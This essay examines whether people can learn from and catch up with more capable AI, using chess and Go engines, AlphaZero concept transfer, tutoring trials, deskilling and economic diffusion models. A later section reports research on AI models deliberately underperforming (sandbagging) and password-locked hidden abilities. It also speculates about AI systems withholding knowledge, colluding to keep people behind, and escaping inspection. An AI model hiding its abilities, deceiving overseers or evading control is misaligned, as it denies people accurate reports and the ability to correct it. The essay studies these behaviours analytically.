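Chess players have had stronger programs for longer but have gained less from them. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves with the choices of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The moves came from the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, the top 20 juniors, the top 20 players over 65, and their opponents. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level mostly know by heart.

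The best chess players improved gradually. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's rose by only about 2%. Juniors improved abruptly around 1999, when strong programs for home computers and internet access to other people's games arrived at about the same time. The quality of the top players' moves correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best engine available, but this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate.

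Chess engines that use neural networks became available from 2018, and they had no visible effect on how well the best players played. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called the neural-network program AlphaZero a "hero" and changed his style under its influence, but his moves matched the engine's no better than before. The top players' moves got worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of shorter time limits and playing from home during the pandemic.

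The older engines had been well ahead of any human for a decade, so a stronger teacher may have had little to add. Bilalić and colleagues also cite a study of the 1980s in which chess computers helped players in West Germany, who could buy them, but only players weaker than the computers. So a teacher has to be ahead of the pupil, but being much further ahead seems to add little, as the logistic version of the catch-up equation would predict. Another possible explanation is that some top players have little room to improve, because they already reach an accuracy of 97% over a whole year.

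### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess players usually use engines to study positions that already interest them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't know to look for. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself.

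AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as another list of numbers, $v$, that works as a set of weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a concept, they took a line of play that AlphaZero had preferred and one that it had rejected from the same starting point. They then looked for the simplest $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

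$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, leaves most of those entries at zero.

This method produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless for teaching. To filter them, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each concept fitted AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted grandmasters' games, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

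Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles built on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation or name for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

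| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position.

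The study had no comparison group that practised on equally strange puzzles without AlphaZero's answers, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for odd moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though players at this level do that anyway. The study also did not test whether they remembered the concepts weeks later. But the result suggests that a machine can pass on something like tacit knowledge, because the grandmasters learned from worked examples, much as an apprentice does, and Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly in words.

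### Reading a machine's proof

Mathematicians have begun to learn from AI in a different way, by studying its proofs. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, two AI systems, together solved problem 728 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The final proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could be sure it was valid before any of them had understood it. Hales's referees, by contrast, could follow the plan of the sphere-packing proof but could not check all of it.

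In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Nat Sothanaphan (2026) translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another. The proof turns this into a question about the binomial coefficient $\binom{2m}{m}$ and uses a nineteenth-century rule that the number of times a prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ is the number of carries when you add $m$ to itself in base $p$. For example, $\binom{6}{3}$ is 20. In base 2 the number 3 is written 11, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides 20 exactly twice. The proof shows by counting that some values of $m$ produce enough carries for all the small primes at once.

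Sothanaphan's translation lets other mathematicians follow the argument and shows that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Mathematicians learned a new fact from the machine but few new ideas, and they could understand the proof partly because its ideas were familiar. A proof built on entirely new concepts would be a harder test. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the community around the website also had to reconstruct what Erdős had meant to ask.

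Proofs in ordinary language are harder to trust. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a test made up of ten research questions that they had already answered privately. OpenAI released one of its models' attempts and at first thought the model's answer to the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after seeing the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. A convincing but wrong proof wastes its readers' time and teaches them very little.

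### Learning from AI tutors

In trials with students, the results depend heavily on how the AI behaves. Kestin and colleagues (2025) studied 194 physics students at Harvard. One week, half of them learned about surface tension at home with an AI tutor while the other half solved problems in groups in class. The next week they swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. The median score on a short test was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutor, so the gain with the tutor was more than twice as large. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

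The gain is much larger than the average for human tutoring, but the study covered two introductory lessons and tested students immediately afterward. The tutor also depended on human teachers, since Kestin's team had given it worked solutions and told it to reveal only one step at a time.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of AI help among nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. During four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some pupils used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others used a version that gave hints written by teachers and held back the answers. A third group had only textbooks and notes. On practice problems, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils with the hint version scored 127% higher.

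All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, although they did not think they had learned less. Many had asked it for answers. The hints prevented this harm, but pupils who had used them did only about as well as the textbook group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. A practice score achieved with AI is therefore a poor measure of what a pupil has learned.

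Two trials from 2026 found similar harm among adults. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored well, and those who let it write the code scored badly. But they chose how to use it, so the higher scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The study came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

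In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues ran experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people did worse without it and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short to lose a skill, so the result probably reflects lower motivation after the help disappears. It remains unclear whether the effect lasts.

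AI can do better when its designers build it to teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, learners who got mathematics hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without help improved by about 2%. Hints written by human tutors led to somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance.

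AI can also coach some physical skills, for example by giving students feedback as they practise simulated surgery. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials with 281 medical students. One trial found no significant difference between AI coaching and a human expert, and another found better scores with the AI. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* also pooled similar trials and found identical results on one scale of surgical skill. The AI groups did slightly better on another scale, but most of that evidence came from a single flawed study, and students found the AI more distracting. Japanese spinners in the 1880s needed somebody like Nield beside them to learn such skills, and a program that can measure a learner's movements may replace part of that teaching.

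So far, a more capable AI doesn't seem to be a much better teacher. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined many studies and found no significant difference in learning outcomes between those that used ChatGPT's older model, GPT-3.5, and those that used the more capable GPT-4. It suggests that ordinary coursework rarely needed the newer model's extra ability. If that pattern holds, an AI's lead over people could grow a great deal without people learning from it any faster.

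Nearly all these trials also taught material that human experts already knew, such as school algebra and first-year physics. Teaching it better could bring many more people up to the level of today's experts, which would be a large gain, but it would not bring the experts closer to AI. Of the experiments described here, only the AlphaZero study taught people something that came from the machine.

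### When skills fade

People who rely on AI may lose abilities they already had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The program marks possible adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous) on the doctor's screen. The clinics still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

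Before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop of six percentage points matters because a missed adenoma may later become cancer.

But the study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed. In the later period doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. Since randomised trials have generally found that such programs help doctors detect more adenomas, the later patients may have had fewer of them, or the doctors may have been busier, as the clinics did more examinations after AI arrived. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Dependence on AI may have contributed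 to the fall, but the study does not establish that it did.

Even if the loss is real, it may not matter to patients as long as the program is always available. Few people worry that calculators have made them slower at long division. The objection is that a doctor who can no longer find adenomas also can't tell when the program has missed one. Having the program available also does nothing to improve doctors' unaided ability.

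Go professionals, by contrast, improved while using programs heavily. They study with the programs at home but can't use them in tournament games, so only what they remember and understand can help them win. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot were free to use it during practice. The difference suggests that people can learn a lot from a stronger AI if they regularly have to perform without it, though Go professionals are also unusually talented and motivated.

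### How far behind people remain

Whether Go players have narrowed the gap depends on which program we use for comparison. Shin and colleagues judged every move with KataGo, so the rise in quality means that professionals have moved closer to one fixed standard. The frontier moved much further in the same period. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best Go program before AlphaGo had a rating of only about 2,000, while the best human had almost 4,000. Ratings of this kind, named after their inventor Arpad Elo, come from results. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

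$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half.

AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 in 2017, and Beheim reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. At face value, the best human in history would win fewer than one game in a thousand against it. The comparison is rough because AlphaGo Zero never played in human tournaments. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739. If DeepMind's scale matches the one used for humans, today's best players may be about as strong as that version, which would put them about ten years behind the machines.

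In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two out of three games against KataGo, starting each with two extra stones on the board. According to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, Shin had five hours for the final game and KataGo only 20 seconds a move. A student commenting on Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, an online course about the match, used a program to estimate that the two stones were worth about 19 points. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then ranked first, had the same two-stone advantage but lost to the Chinese program Fine Art. People may therefore have regained some ground since the programs first overtook them, but four games with different programs and time limits are weak evidence.

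In chess the gap has clearly grown. The highest human rating Bilalić and colleagues list is Carlsen's 2,872, which he reached in 2013 and again in 2019. The best commercial engine reached that level in 2006. Carlsen is now rated 2,851 and Stockfish more than 3,550. By Elo's formula, a 700-point lead means the engine would score about 98% in a long match, though engine and human ratings come from separate lists and are hard to compare exactly. The best player was level with the best engine in 2006 and is now about twenty years behind. The lag has grown by a year every year because the top human rating has hardly moved.

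Chess players now make better moves than they did in 1985, although the gap between them and programs is wider than ever. Go players improved faster but have recovered at most a small part of the ground they lost to programs between 2015 and 2017. Both groups resemble a country that grows richer while its share of the leader's income falls or stays low. Chess and Go also have fixed rules, so the result shows whether a move was good, and a program can show why by playing out the moves that follow. In most other fields, it is harder even to tell whether people are learning from AI or only repeating its answers.

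## Would an AI that is ahead let its abilities spread?

Go professionals could learn from KataGo because its developers gave it away. They had little to lose, since a Go program is useful only for Go. An AI that is ahead in science or engineering would be worth far more to whoever controls it, and the argument for catch-up fails if they keep its abilities to themselves.

The party that controls whether an AI system's abilities spread might be the company or government that owns the system and decides who may use it. It might also be the system itself, if it comes to pursue aims that its developers did not choose and to decide for itself what to reveal. When a chatbot today refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, the developer is the one withholding the information, because it trained the chatbot to refuse. Most of the research on leaders and followers in AI is about owners, and much of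 it starts from a dispute between Bostrom and Hanson.

### Could one project outrun the leaks?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He compares how long AI takes to go from human ability to far beyond it with how far the second project lags behind the first. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If the rise to superintelligence takes decades, several projects will probably make that transition at the same time. If it takes days, the first project will finish before the second has begun. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

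Bostrom illustrates the middle case with a rival six months behind. The leading project takes nine months to bring its system from human level to what he calls the crossover, where the system itself does most of the work of improving it. The system reaches strong superintelligence three months later, which is three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The rival is still only six months behind, but the leader is now powerful enough to stop it from advancing.

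Rivals normally catch up by hiring each other's staff, spying and copying published results. Bostrom thought an AI system would be better than a human organisation at preventing this. Employees have interests of their own, so some leave and some sell or reveal secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, and a competitor cannot hire one of them away.

Hanson argued the other side in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and again in 2014 in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a reply to Bostrom's book ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). He thinks progress comes from many small improvements made in many places, so one project is unlikely to outgrow everybody else combined. Improvements also leak, and a lead in one kind of tool rarely becomes a lead in all of them. Hanson's UberTool, a company that would keep its main improvements to itself, was a business plan he expected investors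 to doubt. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would make his own group better at building tools. By 1968 his laboratory had demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on a screen. Other companies took up these ideas, and his group never pulled away from the rest of the industry.

Hanson has been right about leaks so far. Rival AI developers have stayed within months of each other, and leaders have sometimes given away a method by describing their product. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing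 to answer.

He has been less right in expecting an advantage to stay confined to one ability. Developers now use much the same training methods to produce a single system that translates, writes programs and answers physics questions, so a better method improves many abilities at once. Even a rival that learns through leaks exactly how the leader trained its model may be unable to pay for the same training. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

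The central part of Bostrom's argument concerns what happens after the crossover, so it has not yet been tested. AI does a growing share of AI research, but people still direct it. Kokotajlo also argued in 2019 that a leader could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump, because an ordinary lag between rivals may be enough if progress is very fast.

### Models of rival states

Gan's model of a leading and a following country adds the follower's own research to Nelson and Phelps's equation. Let $F$ be the leader's capability and $F_B$ the follower's. In the simplest version,

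$$F_B' = a + \delta\,(F - F_B),$$

where $a$ is the progress the follower makes by its own research and $\delta$ is the rate at which diffusion closes the gap. If the leader advances at a steady speed $\nu$, the gap settles at

$$\frac{\nu - a}{\delta}.$$

A follower therefore never overtakes the leader if its own research is slower than the leader's advance. In an invented example, the leader gains 10 units a year, the follower gains 2 through its own research, and diffusion closes the gap at a rate of 40% a year. The gap settles at 20 units, or two years of the leader's progress. If the leader halves the diffusion rate by keeping better secrets, the gap settles at 40 units, or four years, so even partial secrecy can keep a follower much further behind.

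If the leader halts with a gap of $G$, the follower needs

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

to draw level. With the same invented numbers, a follower that was two years behind needs about four, because it has less and less left to copy.

Gan's full version also lets research speed up as models improve and computing grows. In its scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both are equally capable. The leader could cut the share of its computing used for research from half to under 1% and stay ahead. Once the leader had halted, better secrecy would not delay the follower much, since halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to about 15.

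In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two rival blocs after the arrival of AI that can do any human job. The leader may be ahead in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI, and its hardware. Each gap by itself tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps also widen each other, because wide use produces experience that improves the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

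When hardware is plentiful, a lead dies out only if

$$d_x\, d_z > \beta\rho.$$

Here $d_x$ and $d_z$ are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would shrink by themselves, $\beta$ is how strongly wider use improves quality, and $\rho$ is how strongly better quality widens use. If both gaps would shrink by themselves at 20% a year, the left side is 0.04, so the lead grows when $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both just above 0.2, even though the follower copies steadily.

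Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. About a fifth of the runs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

Those shares depend heavily on one of the ranges. Sytsma let the gap in quality change by itself at any rate from shrinking 30% a year to growing 50% a year, with every rate equally likely. In about five eighths of the runs, a lead in technology reinforced itself, much as in Bostrom's account of what follows the crossover, and those runs could not converge. They produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, while only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs ended with a gap that large. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely extreme dominance is without knowing whether AI will improve itself faster than followers can copy it, and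 Sytsma presents the results as conditional, not as a forecast.

The follower in this model can also restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow its research. Sytsma tested a package of such measures, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the cases where technology did not reinforce itself, but in only 6% of those where it did. Starting the measures earlier generally helped more than making them stronger.

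Forethought asks whether one country could end up producing nearly everything in the world without using force. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. A country that produced more than half could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Forethought thinks the United States might pass that mark, since a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take its share to about 70%.

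Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing of the objections it considers. AI's thinking is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to instruct German workers in German factories. The robots those workers built would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. Forethought calls its essay speculative and concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. Its government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

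A commenter on the version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted on the forum LessWrong objects that leaking, spying and diffusion all happen at human speed, so a country whose AI was improving itself could be far ahead before they had much effect. The commenter thinks a head start of years would certainly be enough and a head start of months might be. This answers the point about spies better than the point about German factories, because a leader that needs foreign factories to grow has to show foreigners how to use its technology, unless it can build its own robots and factories quickly enough.

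### When the follower is humanity

In all three models, the follower can run the same kind of machine as the leader. In Gan's model, the follower's research speeds up tenfold as its own AI becomes more capable over the range the model covers. Learning from AI does not make people think ten times faster, so this assumption fits people using AI much better than unaided people.

Forethought's main reason to expect diffusion partly applies to AI. An AI system that could not yet do physical work would need people to build its chips, run its power stations and do its experiments, and it would have to explain enough for them to do so. This reason no longer applies if, as Sytsma assumes, AI can replace any worker. People can therefore probably bargain for the most knowledge before robots can replace them.

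None of the three models includes an AI that keeps secrets from its owners. Sytsma assumes that owners can rely on their systems and leaves out loss of control. Gan includes loss of control, but only as part of a monthly risk of catastrophe, so the AI never becomes a third party with its own technology to guard.

People own the computers that the leading AI runs on, an advantage that no follower nation had. Japan, for example, could not inspect British mills whenever it liked or shut them down.

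### How AI differs from a national leader

The table compares a leading nation, such as Britain in the cotton age, with both kinds of AI leader.

| | Leading nation | Owners of AI | AI acting on its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent holders of the knowledge | Many firms and thousands of workers | A few companies and their staff | Possibly one system in many copies |
| Competition among them | Strong among machine makers | Strong so far | None if there is only one system |
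| People who leave or defect | Many emigrated | Staff change jobs, and thieves can copy files | Copies may all refuse alike |
| Gain from selling | Large | Large for access, doubtful for teaching | Depends on what it needs from people |
| Control over what the follower learns | Bans on goods and emigration | Rules for each account | Possibly a separate decision for every answer |
| Speed of the frontier | Around 2% a year | Much faster | Perhaps faster still |

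Any of a million human workers might leak a secret, but a million copies of one AI system have the same weights, so if one is disposed to keep a secret, the others probably are too. But copying can also make secrets harder to keep, because people can put a question to thousands of fresh copies that remember nothing of earlier attempts, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Having few owners makes secrecy easier too, because they are easier to coordinate. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and to make sure many parties keep access to the best AI.

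Selling can spread a technology without teaching buyers anything. A foreigner who bought British cloth learned nothing about making it, while one who bought a spinning frame could become a competitor. Platt Brothers, which sold spinning machines, sent engineers abroad because nobody would order more machines until the first ones worked. A company that sells answers is like the cloth makers, since its customers pay every month for as long as they cannot do the work themselves. A company that sells tutoring is closer to Platt Brothers, but customers may prefer answers, as many of the Turkish pupils did. Competition between AI companies therefore makes access to AI likely, but gives people much less reason to expect instruction.

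Britain could ban machine exports or stop spinners from emigrating, but it could not control what each foreign customer understood. An AI system could answer one person fully and another vaguely, or leave out the step that makes a method work, and anyone less capable might not notice.

Researchers have already seen AI systems hide ability under artificial conditions. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave models multiplication problems and planted a document saying that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic skills. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 34% of the problems correctly, compared with 99% when the document favoured high scores. The test shows that a model can underperform on purpose when it has a reason to, but not how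 often models do this in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied both the reason and the evidence for it.

People can also recover abilities that a system hides. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to behave like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. A little more training on good examples often brought the hidden ability back without the password. Training with only a score for each answer often worked too, which matters for abilities no person has, because people could not write good examples of them. But the researchers had hidden these abilities themselves, and a system guarding its own might resist further training.

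Schut and colleagues did not need AlphaZero's cooperation, because they extracted the concepts directly from its network. Follower nations could not read a master spinner's knowledge from his brain in this way. The method requires the model's weights, so it is available to an AI system's owners and to anyone using a model with published weights, but not to customers who use a model through a website. People would also lose this option if the system moved to computers they did not control.

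Of the factors in the table, speed favours the AI leader most. Slater's mill could still make money with a 21-year-old machine design because cotton technology changed slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. On the trends they described in early 2025, each year's progress was equivalent to a more than thirtyfold increase in the computing power used for training. That estimate includes a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training, which is an informal figure from Anthropic.

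A design that leaked from such a field after 21 years would be far behind the frontier. But a cure or a proof stays useful however old it is, so slow leaks could make people much more knowledgeable even as the gap grew. Leaks could also be faster than the LessWrong commenter assumes when the follower is another AI developer, because a stolen file takes hours to copy and works at once. People would still have to learn what the file contains.

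### A leader that wants to teach

An AI might instead want people to advance, because its developers succeeded in giving it that aim. Leading nations have taught followers before, but mostly for pay and on a small scale. If ten million people each studied with an AI for an hour a day, they would receive about 1.8 million person-years of teaching in one year, at 2,000 hours per person-year. That is nearly 200 times what Meiji Japan got from all the foreigners its government hired.

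Each pupil would also have a private AI teacher that could patiently explain the same step many times, in different ways. It could teach in the pupil's own language from the first day, whereas Japanese readers waited decades for technical books in theirs. It also would not have to leave when a contract ended, or divide its time between teaching and running a railway.

An AI willing to teach could also improve its explanations. Schut and colleagues tested their concepts on a weak version of AlphaZero before showing any to grandmasters. Maia, a program that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built in 2020, learned from amateur chess games to predict the moves, including the mistakes, that players of a given strength would make. An AI with good models of human learners could test thousands of explanations on those models and give people the ones that worked. No human teacher has had such a tool,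 though nobody knows whether it would work for ideas much harder than chess.

Even if an AI taught people what it knew, they would learn only at human speed. They would also have trouble telling whether it was really willing to teach them, because an AI trying to keep them behind could teach a lot of useful material and withhold what mattered most. Some fields have ways to check what is taught, such as mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof. Checks are much weaker in politics or medicine, where people may take years to discover that an explanation was misleading. Even an honest AI might decide that comfort is better for people than capability, and do things for them that they could have learned to do.

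### Several AIs at once

Competition might spread AI's knowledge even if no AI system cares about teaching people. If several systems with different aims were ahead of people, one might sell what another withheld, as Belgium sold machines that Britain would not sell. One system could also explain another's discoveries or point out gaps in the other's lessons. People could look for disagreements between the systems' accounts without having to trust any one system.

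The systems might instead agree to keep people behind. A few parties that can watch each other closely could maintain such an agreement more easily than the British machine makers could have. Forethought gives a reason for the weaker members of any such group to refuse. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. An AI system that helped to exclude people would risk being excluded next. But Forethought also suggests ways around this problem, such as a shared ideology or technology that makes promises binding. AI systems might be better than governments at making binding promises, because they could perhaps inspect each other's code.

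### What each side needs to be true

The objection that the leader will control the spread of its abilities holds only if a single AI system, or a united group of them, is so far ahead that leaks no longer matter. That leader must also need nothing people could offer in exchange for its knowledge, and people must be unable to extract the knowledge by inspecting or retraining the AI. Owners of AI do not meet these conditions today, because they compete, they need customers and staff, and their rivals have repeatedly matched them within months. They could meet them later if one project passed Bostrom's crossover well before the others and its government stopped it from selling.

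An AI acting on its own account to keep its abilities from spreading would have the most trouble escaping inspection. As long as people hold its weights and run its computers, they can question it, retrain it and search its network, so it is less able to keep secrets than any nation has been. If it gets control of its own computers, most of the ways national secrets leaked no longer apply, because it has no workers who could emigrate and may not need to sell anything.

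It would take less for people to have access to powerful AI than to learn from it. Competition between owners would be enough to keep it available to people who can pay. For people to become more capable themselves, some leader would have to gain from teaching them or simply want to, and they would need a way to check what they were taught. There is no evidence yet that a system more capable than people in most fields would want to teach them, and the experiments on hidden abilities involved systems that people could still examine and retrain.

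## If AI stopped improving, would people catch up?

In both diffusion models, the follower ends up further behind when the frontier advances faster, so people would have their best chance of catching up if AI stopped improving. AI could stop improving at technological maturity, which Bostrom describes as a state in which almost nothing remains to invent. It could also stop earlier, if governments halted AI development and kept it halted.

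### How long it would take

Let $r$ be the follower's level as a share of the frontier. With the frontier at rest ($\lambda = 0$) and a follower that only copies, the Nelson–Phelps equation becomes

$$r' = \varphi\,(1 - r),$$

and the logistic one becomes

$$r' = c\,r\,(1 - r).$$

In both, $r$ keeps rising towards 1, so the gap eventually closes. Going from a starting share $r_0$ to a share $R$ takes

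$$\frac{1}{\varphi}\ln\frac{1-r_0}{1-R} \quad\text{years in the first and}\quad \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{R\,(1-r_0)}{r_0\,(1-R)} \quad\text{in the second.}$$

The table gives the time to reach 90% of the frontier when the follower learns at 4% a year.

| Starting share of frontier | Nelson–Phelps | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 years | 55 years |
| 10% | 55 years | 110 years |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 228 years |
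| 0.0001% | 58 years | 400 years |

In the Nelson–Phelps version, a follower far behind the frontier gains about 4% of the frontier's level in the first year, so its exact starting point hardly matters. A follower at 0.1% of the frontier's level would grow about fortyfold in that year, so the logistic version is more believable for gaps this large. In the logistic version, the follower takes 58 years to get from 0.1% to 1% and another 60 to reach 10%.

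Doubling the learning rate would halve both times, so better teaching would help a great deal. People could also work some things out for themselves. If their own research added 1% a year, the logistic time would fall from 228 years to about 160.

The lag in years becomes a misleading measure of the gap once the frontier stops growing. Suppose the frontier had been growing 20% a year before it stopped. A follower at 0.1% of the frontier is then about 35 years behind. In the Nelson–Phelps version, the follower reaches 90% of the frontier 58 years after the frontier stops. The leader passed that level just before stopping, so the lag has grown to 58 years even though the gap has almost closed.

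### A limit on what people can absorb

Both equations assume that the follower can eventually learn everything the leader knows. Unaided human minds may not be able to. Nobody has measured such a limit, but suppose, for illustration, that it is 5% of the frontier.

The follower then approaches 5% of the frontier instead of 100%, and a faster learning rate only gets it there sooner. Starting from 0.1% and learning at 4% a year, it reaches 90% of that limit after 57 years in the Nelson–Phelps version and 152 in the logistic one. At 40% a year, it takes 6 and 15 years respectively.

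Computers can no longer improve at nearly all chess endings with up to seven pieces, because they have already worked out perfect play. People have learned some of these endings. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a rook that a computer defended perfectly, and he failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

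There are other endings that no one has learned to play well. With a rook and knight against two knights, the stronger side can sometimes force checkmate, but it may need 262 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé judged that a grandmaster understands those moves no better than a beginner. The correct moves are free online and will never change, but most of them seem to have no pattern simple enough for a person to learn. People may also not have tried very hard, since such positions almost never occur in real games.

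The length of a working life could also limit how far people catch up. If an idea takes sixty years of study to understand, nobody will understand it, even with a perfect teacher. Human enhancement might raise this limit, which restricts people using AI much less.

### When the gap closes, freezes or widens

With the follower's own progress $g$ included, the Nelson–Phelps ratio settles at

$$\frac{c}{c + \lambda - g}$$

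whenever $g$ is below $\lambda$. The logistic ratio settles above zero only if $g + c$ exceeds $\lambda$. Adding a limit on ability, fixed at some absolute level, gives four cases.

| | Frontier at rest | Frontier growing at a steady rate $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| **No limit on the follower** | Gap closes in both versions | Closes only if $g$ reaches $\lambda$. Otherwise it freezes in the Nelson–Phelps version. In the logistic version it freezes if $\lambda$ is below $g + c$ and widens without end if not |
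| **Fixed limit on the follower** | Closes if the frontier stopped within the follower's reach, and otherwise freezes | Widens without end in both versions |

Here a frozen gap means a constant ratio.

In their 2002 draft, Benhabib and Spiegel say that in the borderline case of the logistic version, where $\lambda$ equals $g + c$ exactly, the follower keeps its starting share of the frontier forever. But under their equation, the share falls slowly. If $c$ is 4%, a follower that starts at half the frontier drops to a third of it after 25 years and a sixth after 100.

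If unaided minds do have a fixed limit, the final outcome depends on whether the frontier stops and how far above that limit it is when it does, regardless of how fast people learn. For people using AI, the top row of the table is the better guide, so their learning rate and the speed of the frontier still matter.

### What happened when the frontier slowed

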